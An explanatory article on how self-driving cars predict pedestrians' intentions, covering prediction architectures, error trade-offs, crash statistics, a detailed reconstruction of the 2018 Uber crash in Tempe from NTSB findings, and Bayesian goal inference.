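# How self-driving cars infer what pedestrians and other road users intend, and what happens when they are wrong

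## Why a self-driving car has to work out what other people are trying to do

In a self-driving car, an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets and weather. The car shares those streets with other road users, including pedestrians, cyclists, human drivers and anyone else whose movement affects how the car should drive. The ADS must choose its path before these people have finished choosing theirs, so it has to estimate what they are trying to do. Engineers usually call this intention prediction.

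Suppose a woman is standing at a kerb, facing the road, as a car approaches at 25 mph from 30 metres away. The car's sensors measure her position well, and her speed is zero. If she is waiting for a bus, the car should drive past. If she is waiting for a gap in the traffic and thinks she has found one, it should slow down. The measurements are the same in both cases. A forecast that extends her present motion will always predict that she stays on the kerb. Most people at most kerbs do stay put, so this forecast will usually be right, but it can't predict that she will step off. The two cases differ in her objective, which no sensor measures. Her objective is what she wants to achieve and how much time, effort and risk she will accept to achieve it.

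The faster a car is going, the less time it has to wait and see what a pedestrian will do. Suppose she is 30 metres ahead, and hard braking on a dry road takes 7 metres per second off the car's speed every second. At 25 mph the car needs about 9 metres to stop, so it can put off the decision for almost two seconds, by which time she may well have shown what she intends. At 45 mph it needs 29 metres and can wait only about a twentieth of a second, so it has to act on a guess about her.

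### From sensor readings to a chosen path

Textbooks divide the work of an ADS into five steps. Detection groups the readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and marks where there is an object. Classification labels the object, for example as a pedestrian, cyclist or car. Tracking links it to earlier detections of the same object. The linked past positions are its tracking history, which the system uses to calculate its speed and direction. Prediction uses the label, the history and usually a map to estimate where the object will be over the next few seconds. Motion planning then uses those predictions to choose the car's own trajectory, a path with times attached. The cycle repeats several times a second.

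Software can make assumptions about a road user's goal before the prediction step, when it labels what it has detected. It may expect a cyclist to follow the lane and allow for a pedestrian crossing, but assign no goal to an object it cannot classify. This link between label and goal mattered in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Planning also involves assumptions about goals, for instance when the planned path depends on other people giving way.

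In a modular system, engineers build the steps as separate components and specify what information passes between them. The predictor receives a list of objects, and the planner receives a list of predicted movements. Anyone can open the predictor to inspect the system's assumptions about pedestrians, which will be something like a list of permitted goals or a prior, the probability assigned to each goal before the person has moved. After a crash, investigators can see which goal the software assigned to each person, and when. The drawback is that any information that doesn't fit the interface between components is lost. If the tracker passes on only a box with a position and a speed, the predictor receives no information about the woman's glance over her shoulder.

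An end-to-end system goes from sensor data to the car's trajectory through one network, or several that engineers train together, often by imitating recorded human driving. Such a system can use a pedestrian's glance, because no interface between components discards it. Its assumptions about what pedestrians want are implicit in how the recorded drivers behaved near similar pedestrians and in the score that training maximises. If those drivers seldom slowed for people at kerbs, the network will probably learn not to slow either, even though no line of code states that people at kerbs stay where they are. In many intermediate designs, engineers add readable outputs, such as detected objects or predicted paths, to a network that they train as a whole. These outputs help, but it takes separate testing to establish that the driving decision depends on them.

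### Four things a system can infer

Engineers have to decide what the system should estimate about the woman, whichever design they pick. The four common choices have quite different drawbacks.

The simplest approach is to predict, yes or no, whether a pedestrian wants to cross, regardless of whether she has started. The car can use a probability of, say, 0.3 directly in a rule for slowing down, and people can label training examples by watching video. But this approach doesn't predict when she will cross, how fast or along what path, and the planner needs all of that to calculate whether slowing by 5 mph is enough.

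A goal is the place or manoeuvre a road user is heading for, such as the far kerb or, for a driver, a left turn. A woman heading for the far kerb still has that goal while she stops to let a van pass, so a forecast based on it can stay correct through the pause and extend further into the future than one based on her movement alone. The system has to be given a list of possible goals, however. A map can supply crossings and bus stops, but not the friend she has just recognised across the street, and a system with a fixed list will attribute her movement to whichever listed goal fits best.

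A reward function is a formula that scores states and actions by how much the system assumes a person wants them. It might subtract one point for each second a pedestrian waits and many thousands if she is hit. Unlike a yes-or-no prediction of whether she will cross, this formula lets the system predict what she would do if the car behaved differently. Crossing scores higher than waiting if the car slows and the gap grows, but lower if the car keeps its speed. However, many formulas fit the same behaviour. Someone who lets a gap go by may be cautious, in no hurry, or unaware of the gap, and the recording looks alike in each case.

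Finally, a system can estimate a distribution over trajectories: perhaps a 70% chance that she stays, 20% that she sets off at walking pace within a second, and 10% that she runs. A planner can use this form most directly, because it can check each of the car's candidate paths against each of hers. Networks can learn such distributions from recorded traffic without anyone naming a goal, but they need a lot of data, and the behaviour that matters most is rare in it. A distribution also doesn't include the reasons for her movements, which makes it hard to judge whether it will be accurate on an unfamiliar street. If the system computes the distribution before considering the car's next move, the distribution leaves out her reaction to that move.

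A model can use these estimates together. *LOKI* (Girase, Gang and colleagues, 2021) is an older attempt to do this, with a dataset and model built from recordings made in central Tokyo. The dataset has 644 scenes averaging 12.6 seconds, with labels five times a second for more than 28,000 road users. *LOKI* separates long-term goals from short-term intents. A goal is the final position a road user wants to reach within the forecast period, and an intent is how the road user goes about reaching it. In practice, the intent label records the action the road user will be taking 0.8 seconds later, which is narrower than crossing intention as defined above. For pedestrians, the possible actions are moving, waiting to cross, crossing and stopped. The woman at the kerb could be either "waiting to cross" or "stopped", and an annotator can tell which only by judging what she is trying to do.

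The model built by Girase and colleagues takes three seconds of past movement and proposes a final position for each road user. It then steps through the next five seconds, predicting an intent at each step and using that intent to predict the next position. The proposed final position depends only on the road user's own past movement, because the researchers treat long-term goals as independent of other people. This assumption is convenient but not always true, since a pedestrian who sees a steady stream of cars may give up on one crossing and walk to the next.

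For pedestrians the results were mixed. When the model predicted a single path, conditioning on intents cut the average position error from 0.61 to 0.56 metres. When it predicted 20 paths and only the best one counted, intents made no useful difference (0.36 metres without them, 0.37 with). Girase and colleagues suspect that their pedestrian labels are too coarse and change too slowly to add much. The scoring rule may also be partly responsible, because a model that predicts 20 paths can include both a crossing and a wait without having to estimate which is likelier. A planner needs that estimate. The 5-centimetre gain in the single-path test is also an average over all pedestrians, so it reveals little about the few who are standing at a kerb and about to step off. For vehicles, where the labels include left turns, right turns and lane changes, intents helped in both tests.

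### Two ways to be wrong

The system can miss a pedestrian's intention to cross, in which case the car keeps its speed and may kill someone. It can also infer an intention that isn't there and brake for a woman who is waiting for her bus. A single needless stop is nearly harmless, but braking this way at every busy bus stop throws passengers about, raises the risk that the driver behind will hit the car, and blocks the street for everyone else, including ambulances. A stopped car can also still be involved in a crash. Of the 186 crashes that the robotaxi company Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, 82 happened while its car was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), though that count does not separate needless stops from necessary ones.

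A little arithmetic shows why caution alone does not solve the problem. Let *p* be the probability that the woman steps out, *M* the cost of failing to brake when she does, and *B* the cost of braking when she does not. If braking always prevents the collision, the car should brake whenever

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*).

If hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the chance of hitting one is above about 1 in 10,000, so it will stop for practically everyone near a kerb. Real planning software also has gentler options, such as slowing to 15 mph or moving over within the lane. These make the choice less stark, but the car still has to trade the risk of a collision against needless disruption.

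The problem is worse because few people standing at a kerb step out. In an invented example, a car passes 1,000 people at kerbs, and 20 of them step out. Its predictor catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The car then brakes for 19 people who step out and 49 who do not, and it still misses one. A lower threshold for braking might catch that person but cause many more needless stops. To reduce both kinds of error without driving more slowly, the system has to get better at distinguishing people who will step out from those who will not.

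### What the mistakes cost

When a car fails to anticipate a pedestrian's movement, the harm depends heavily on speed. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over, and weighted them to match the national mix of injuries. The table's risks at 20, 35 and 50 mph come from *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where Monfort and Mueller work. The risks at 25 and 45 mph come from the study's formula, with every factor except speed set to its average. The stopping distances again assume hard braking on a dry road, with no delay before braking starts.

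| Speed | Distance covered in one second | Distance needed to stop | Risk of death for a pedestrian hit at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 8.9 m | 6 m | 1% |
| 25 mph | 11.2 m | 9 m | about 3% |
| 35 mph | 15.6 m | 17 m | 19% |
| 45 mph | 20.1 m | 29 m | about 60% |
| 50 mph | 22.4 m | 36 m | over 80% |

A pedestrian's risk of dying depends on the speed at impact, so even late braking reduces it. In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 45 mph and is 30 metres from the woman when she steps out. If it brakes at once, it barely stops in time. If the software takes one second to detect that she is crossing, the car hits her at about 36 mph, and her risk of dying is between one in five and one in four. At 25 mph, the car could brake a second late and still stop with room to spare.

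These are averages for adults and don't measure the risk to children. The risk also depends on the vehicle. IIHS estimates that a pedestrian hit at 27 mph has a 30% chance of serious injury from a car of median height and a 62% chance from a median pickup, whose front end is 13 inches higher.

Human drivers set a poor baseline for self-driving cars. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the association of US state highway safety offices, projects that drivers killed 6,732 pedestrians in the United States in 2025, 7% fewer than in 2024 but still 5% more than in 2019. The latest federal count, which uses slightly narrower definitions, is 7,080 for 2024, or 18% of all US road deaths. *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths* (Naumann, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US pedestrian death rate rose by 50% between 2013 and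 2022, while the median change across 27 other high-income countries was a fall of 24.7%.

The global figures for pedestrian deaths are older. WHO's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* (2023) reports 274,000 pedestrian deaths in 2021, 23% of all road deaths. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts total road deaths at 1.16 million in 2025 but gives no separate number for pedestrians.

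Driverless services are still small, though they have grown quickly. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its cars to the public in 14 US cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Its fleet exceeds 4,000 vehicles, according to *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (RTTNews, 2026), and it plans to open in London and Munich. Tesla offers driverless rides in places including Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Amazon's Zoox is testing in Los Angeles and San Francisco and, with a federal exemption for its purpose-built vehicles, has scheduled paid rides in Las Vegas. In China, Baidu and others were already running driverless taxis by 2025.

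## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was coming towards her in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the SUV with an automated driving system that was still in development, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if it failed. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. This was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal.

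The software is long out of date, but the crash is still worth studying in detail because investigators published the system's log of how it classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go. The log appears in two documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the facts about the software. The final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds the board's analysis and conclusions.

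### From a label to a predicted path

Uber's software put each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The class largely determined the goal the software assigned to the object. It generally gave a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of continuing along that lane in the direction of traffic, and it could give a bicycle in a lane the same goal. It then used the goal and the object's tracking history to generate several possible trajectories, which it updated as new positions arrived.

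The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, because it had no typical destination for something it could not identify. It therefore treated each of these objects as stationary, and counted one as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the SUV's path. That is reasonable for a bin or a traffic cone, but dangerous when the unidentified object is moving towards the car's lane.

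The software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross by extending their observed velocity, but only if it had continually detected and classified them as a pedestrian.

Under the remaining rule, the software stopped using an object's tracking history to predict its path whenever the object's class changed. If it had classified something as a "vehicle" for a second and then reclassified it as a "bicycle", it predicted the path as if it had just detected the object. A change of label sometimes means the tracker has mixed up two objects, which could justify discarding the history, but labels also change when a single object is hard to recognise, such as a person walking beside a bicycle at night.

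Both documents say that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, which partly invites the common simplification that the car could not see jaywalkers. Both also make an exception for people whom the system continually classifies as pedestrians, though only the final report specifies that the predicted path could be a midblock crossing. The two statements are compatible if the first is about goals and the second is about extending measured movement. On that reading, the software did not assign anyone the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, but it could predict such a crossing from a person's velocity if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

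In its analysis, the NTSB is clear that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but had no jaywalking goal to assign to them. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* missed this distinction and reported that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. The mistake is understandable, since one sentence in each document seems to blame the missing crosswalk for the missing classification. An engineer who believed the magazine's version would try to improve the classifier. That would have helped, but the predictor would still have discarded its evidence whenever the object's classification changed.

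Uber had good reason to expect people to cross here. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and the company trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. The median beside the crash site had brick paving that looked like a footpath, and signs against crossing. Yet Uber left jaywalking out of the goals its software could assign to pedestrians. Leaving a goal out amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, which no later observation can raise.

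### The last 5.6 seconds

The table combines the speeds, classes and predictions from the final NTSB report. Each prediction applied until the next one replaced it. Herzberg was walking from the SUV's left to its right, from the median towards the far kerb.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the SUV's path | None |
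| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch; along the left lane when the class holds | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None |
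| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path | Plans to steer round the object on its right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Recognises an emergency; suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert; plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new class | No new prediction | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the ADS |

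The speed falls in the last few rows because the SUV was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact. It would have slowed in the same way on an empty road. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the collision.

Herzberg was simply walking across the road, and the sensors tracked her from 5.6 seconds before impact until the car hit her. But the software needed at least two linked positions to calculate her velocity, and each time it changed her class, it was left with only one. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it changed her label from "other" to "vehicle", discarded her earlier positions and predicted that she would stay still. By 3.9 seconds, it had a short history again and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Then the label began to alternate, and for more than a second the software kept losing her history and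 restarting its prediction.

A rough calculation shows how much information the software lost. At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 3 metres from the median kerb. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from that kerb, going by the NTSB's lane widths. She had covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 metres per second, a brisk walk. At that speed she would be about 13 metres from the median when the SUV arrived 3.9 seconds later, and the SUV's lane ran from roughly 10 to 14 metres. Two positions and a straight line were therefore enough to predict a collision while the car was still 243 feet (74 metres) away, without knowing that she was a pedestrian or why she was crossing. These positions are approximate, and an error of a metre or so would shift the forecast, but the direction of her movement was clear.

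Lost history explains only part of the failure. Between 2.6 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the system continuously classified her as a bicycle. This gave the predictor 1.1 seconds of history, in which she probably moved almost 2 metres sideways across the left lane. Yet the log contains no prediction that she would leave that lane. The system seems to have given more weight to the goal it attached to the bicycle label, riding along the lane with the traffic, than to her sideways movement. This is an inference, because the NTSB cautions that path prediction used more factors than its table lists. If it is right, a predictor that kept her tracking history but still assumed that every bicycle in a lane follows the lane could also have failed to predict her path.

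The software's last two predictions before the emergency had little to do with Herzberg's movement either. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as an unknown, stationary object on the edge of the SUV's path and planned to steer round her on the right. That plan would have worked if she had been standing still, but she was walking to the right. Three tenths of a second later she had moved into the gap, and the plan no longer worked. The software reclassified her as a bicycle and again predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in, which was now the SUV's own lane. It recognised the danger because she was already in front of the car.

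### Why the car did not brake

Uber had limited its software's braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, of 5 m/s³. If preventing a collision required exceeding either limit, the software classed the situation as an emergency.

In an emergency, the software waited one second before acting, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. The final NTSB report states explicitly that the operator got no alert when the second began, though IEEE Spectrum reported otherwise. If the danger remained and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car then braked as hard as the limits allowed. If braking within the limits could not prevent it, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, but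 did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which would have had its cars making extreme manoeuvres for no reason. This is the familiar trade-off between missed pedestrians and needless stops, and Uber had some reason for concern. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle ran into the Uber car, though the NTSB does not link these to false alarms. But the rules meant that the car could brake firmly for a moderately urgent hazard and hardly at all for the most urgent ones. An emergency was, by definition, a situation in which braking within the limits would no longer be enough. After another second of driving towards the same obstacle, it would be even less adequate. The car would therefore slow only gently unless the obstacle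 moved, the hazard turned out to be false or the software found a way round.

The limits also meant that the software had to recognise a hazard early. The calculation below is based on the published limits and is not an NTSB result. It assumes that the SUV is travelling at a constant 20 m/s (44.7 mph) on a straight road, that the brakes respond instantly, that the jerk limit applies only while braking builds up, and that the SUV must stop before it reaches the pedestrian's path.

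- Building up to 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³ takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds.
- During this time the car covers 20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 ≈ 25.7 metres and slows to 20 − (5 × 1.4²) / 2 = 15.1 m/s.
- Stopping from 15.1 m/s at a steady 7 m/s² takes another 15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 metres.

The total is about 42 metres. A car moving at 20 m/s covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact. Without the jerk limit, the car would have needed 29 metres. Tempe police found that the SUV could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. That would have stopped it in about 22 metres, so Uber's limits almost doubled the stopping distance.

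When that deadline passed, the software was still using its prediction from 2.5 seconds before impact, of a bicycle riding along the neighbouring lane, which did not call for braking. It did not identify a need to brake until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was only about 22 metres from her.

On these figures, removing the one-second suppression of braking would have changed less than one might expect. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within Uber's own limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph, because the braking force would have taken most of that time to build up. With the same 7 m/s² cap but no jerk limit, the impact speed would have been under 20 mph, which most pedestrians survive. Full braking, applied instantly, might just have stopped the car. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the outcome would have been somewhat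 worse in each case.

### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The XC90's factory-installed City Safety system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of an impending collision, and brake automatically if the driver did not react. City Safety was off whenever Uber's ADS was in control. Volvo and Uber told investigators this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the SUV's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

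Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done. Its engineers varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle to make 20 versions of the approach, with the SUV's position and speed taken from the crash. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. With no reaction from the driver, the SUV hit her at less than 10 mph in three versions and avoided her in the other 17. In those 17, slowing down gave her enough time to walk clear without the SUV having to stop.

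These results probably overstate the system's performance a little. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and the simulated pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated outcomes also exceed the capabilities that the NTSB lists for the system, which could avoid or soften pedestrian collisions at up to 43 mph and cut the car's speed by at most 28 mph. At 1.4 seconds before impact, the SUV was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph. Physical tests broadly agree with the simulations, however. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard 2017 XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided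 a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph.

City Safety had to use Herzberg's movement, because she was still in the next lane 2.5 seconds before impact, but it did not have to infer that she wanted to reach the far side of the road. This production driver-assistance system would have warned of a collision when Uber's far more elaborate software was predicting her path as that of a bicycle traveling up Mill Avenue. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its full capabilities.

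### Uber's changes and its re-simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the two prediction rules that mattered most in the crash. The software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object.

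Uber also changed the braking rules by removing action suppression, allowing hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and raising the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. If the 7 m/s² cap stayed in place, the higher jerk limit alone would shorten the stopping distance at 20 m/s from 42 metres to about 32. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should have priority, so that City Safety could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing suppression. That is encouraging, but it comes from slow driving on a short loop and is weak evidence about performance at 45 mph.

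At the investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path. It started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, almost two seconds earlier than the old braking limits required, and the simulated SUV did not hit her.

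The re-simulation is limited evidence about the prediction rules. Uber ran it and reported the result, and the software it used had changes beyond those to prediction and braking. Most importantly, the new version recognised her as a pedestrian, which the old one never did. With a correct and stable label, even the old rules might have predicted from her velocity that she would cross. A more informative test would have kept the old, wavering labels and changed only how the software handled history, then only the list of goals. Neither NTSB document describes such a test. The rough calculation above suggests that keeping the history could have been enough, provided that the software gave sideways movement more weight than the goal of following the lane.

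### The operator, the company and the cause

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip. Its statement of probable cause does not mention prediction. The phone was streaming a television show. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds, almost the entire period in the table. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction.

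Investigators thought that someone who was watching could have stopped in time. Police put an officer in dark clothing like Herzberg's at the crash site at night with a bicycle, and an officer driving the SUV could see her from 637 feet away. This was an easy test, since the driver was going at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The board estimated more conservatively that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. It took into account that drivers on the curve before the crash site do not usually look beyond their own lane.

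The board found that Uber had contributed to the crash because it did not adequately assess safety risks, oversee its operators effectively, or take adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that seldom fails. It traced all these failings to an inadequate safety culture. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no safety manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing.

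Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing also contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that the board believed strongly indicated impairment. She had a clear view of the SUV's headlights, but the board could not tell whether she misjudged the vehicle's speed, failed to notice it or assumed that it would slow down for her.

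The board treated the prediction rules as a limitation that Uber should have managed. On this view, developmental software will make mistakes, so a company that tests it on public roads needs other safeguards, and Uber had weakened several. That reasoning is sound for a test programme, where the operator is supposed to catch the software's errors. It also explains why the board's six recommendations cover safety plans, permits and the supervision of testing, but not how a system should predict people's movements.

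The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised no danger for the next 4.4 seconds, mostly because of its prediction rules. Misclassification started the failure, but classifiers routinely make mistakes, and the prediction rules turned an uncertain label into a confident forecast that she would stay out of the way. The resulting delay meant the car could no longer stop gently. The braking rules mattered mainly after that, when braking could only make the impact less severe. An attentive operator or an active City Safety system would probably have saved her despite the software's failure, but a car with no operator lacks the first of these safeguards.

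The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. NTSB reports do not assign blame, and US law bars using them as evidence in civil claims for damages. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state eight days after the crash. The company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Under the plea, the offence is an undesignated felony, which the court can reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completes her probation.

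## Inferring where a person is going from how they have moved

Uber's software in Tempe inferred a road user's goal mainly from the label it gave the object. A system can instead infer the goal from how the person has moved. This method, which researchers call goal inference or inverse planning, starts with the path someone has taken so far and finds the goals that would make that path sensible. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and produces a sensible path to it.

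The system first lists the goals the person might have. For each one it calculates a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed movement if that were the goal. It then combines the likelihoods with the priors by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement) = P(movement | goal) × P(goal) / (the sum of that product over every goal on the list)

The division makes the probabilities add up to one, which is fine as long as the person's real goal is on the list.

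The method comes from psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) as an account of how people interpret each other's behaviour, extending their own *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals. Whenever the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was. If the dot went round a wall that had a gap in it, viewers gave a lower rating to a goal it could have reached sooner through the gap, so they were also treating the route it had not taken as evidence.

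A model in which the dot's goal never changed had a correlation of 0.82 with the viewers' ratings. Allowing the goal to change raised this to 0.97, while allowing one intermediate stop gave 0.93. A crude rule that used only the dot's last move did almost as well as the best model, at 0.96, because the last move usually pointed to the goal. It failed when the last move fitted two goals equally well and viewers relied on the earlier path. These results show that inverse planning resembles human judgement, at least about dots in mazes, but not that it correctly predicts where real pedestrians will go.

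### How much a detour counts

Inverse-planning methods assume that people act rationally, as the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes. Taken literally, that would rule out a goal as soon as someone took one step off the shortest path to it. The noisy-rational model is more forgiving. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, use a common version, in which the probability of a step depends on how far out of the way it takes the person:

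P(step | goal) = exp(−β × detour) / K

detour = length of the step + shortest distance left after it − shortest distance left before it

*K* is the sum of the exponential term over all the steps the person could have taken, so that their probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β (Yin and colleagues write it as α) sets how strongly a detour counts against a goal. If β is zero, every step is equally likely under every goal, and the movement gives no information about the goal. If β is very large, people almost always take the shortest path, so one step off the shortest path to a goal nearly rules it out. At β = 1 per metre, each extra metre of detour makes a step about 2.7 times less likely.

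Suppose a woman is walking along a wide pavement, and the system considers two possible goals, the far end of the pavement and the nearest point on the opposite kerb. She turns and walks straight towards the road, and the system updates its estimate every 2 metres. Each 2-metre step involves no detour if she is crossing, but a detour of about 2 metres if she is heading for the far end of the pavement, because it brings her no closer to it. With β = 1 per metre, each step is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if she is crossing as if she is continuing along the pavement. This calculation assumes that *K* is the same for both goals, which is roughly right in open space but can be wrong beside a wall.

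With a prior of 0.1, the odds of crossing start at 1 to 9. The first step makes them 7.4 to 9, a probability of 0.45, and the second makes them 54.6 to 9, or 0.86.

| Prior for crossing | After 2 m | After 4 m | After 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the pavement is 4 metres wide, she reaches the kerb at the end of the second step. Lowering the prior from 0.1 to 0.01 means she has to walk about 2.4 metres further before the calculation reaches any given level of confidence. At a normal pace that takes 1.7 seconds, in which a car at 25 mph covers 19 metres. The delay matters less if the car starts slowing at a low probability, as the consequences of the two errors suggest it should. With a prior of zero, the calculated probability that she will cross stays at zero even if she is standing in the middle of the road, because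 zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero.

### Choosing the goals and their priors

Candidate goals usually come from maps, but the way an engineer places them can easily bias the result. Suppose there are two goals on the near pavement and two on the far one, all with equal priors. The probability of crossing is 0.5, and adding a third goal on the far side raises it to 0.6, though nothing about the pedestrian has changed. Wu, Ruenz and colleagues (2023) identify this problem in *Goal-Oriented Pedestrian Motion Prediction* and define goals around the pedestrian instead of marking places on a map. They draw a square centred on the pedestrian, remove the circle that fits inside it, and divide the remaining area by direction into goal regions, usually twelve.

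This makes the regions consistent from one street to the next, but assuming equal priors still affects the predictions. For someone standing at a straight kerb, about half of all directions lead across the road, so the probability of crossing starts near one half, even though few people at kerbs are about to cross. Counts from recorded traffic would give better priors, ideally with separate counts for places such as bus stops and school gates. Uber had probably driven the Tempe route enough times to estimate how often people crossed there. Engineers can add a small number to every count so that a goal nobody pursued in the recordings doesn't get a prior of zero.

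Recordings can also supply the goals. A system can collect the places where people's paths tend to end, or use a network to propose end points, as the model by Girase and colleagues does. Neither method will find every goal, so it makes sense to add a catch-all goal, "none of these", with a modest prior and a likelihood that doesn't favour any direction.

People also change their minds, and a model that assumes fixed goals handles this very badly. Suppose the woman had walked 20 metres along the pavement before turning. Each 2-metre step was a 2-metre detour for someone who wanted to cross, so ten of them multiplied the odds against crossing by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. She would have to walk another 20 metres towards the road to bring the probability of crossing back to its prior. If the system instead allows a 2% chance before each step that she has switched to the other goal, the probability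 of crossing settles at about 0.003 while she walks along the pavement, then rises to 0.15 after one step towards the road and 0.59 after two. This also lets the probability of a goal rise from a prior of zero, provided that the goal is on the list and the system allows people to switch to it.

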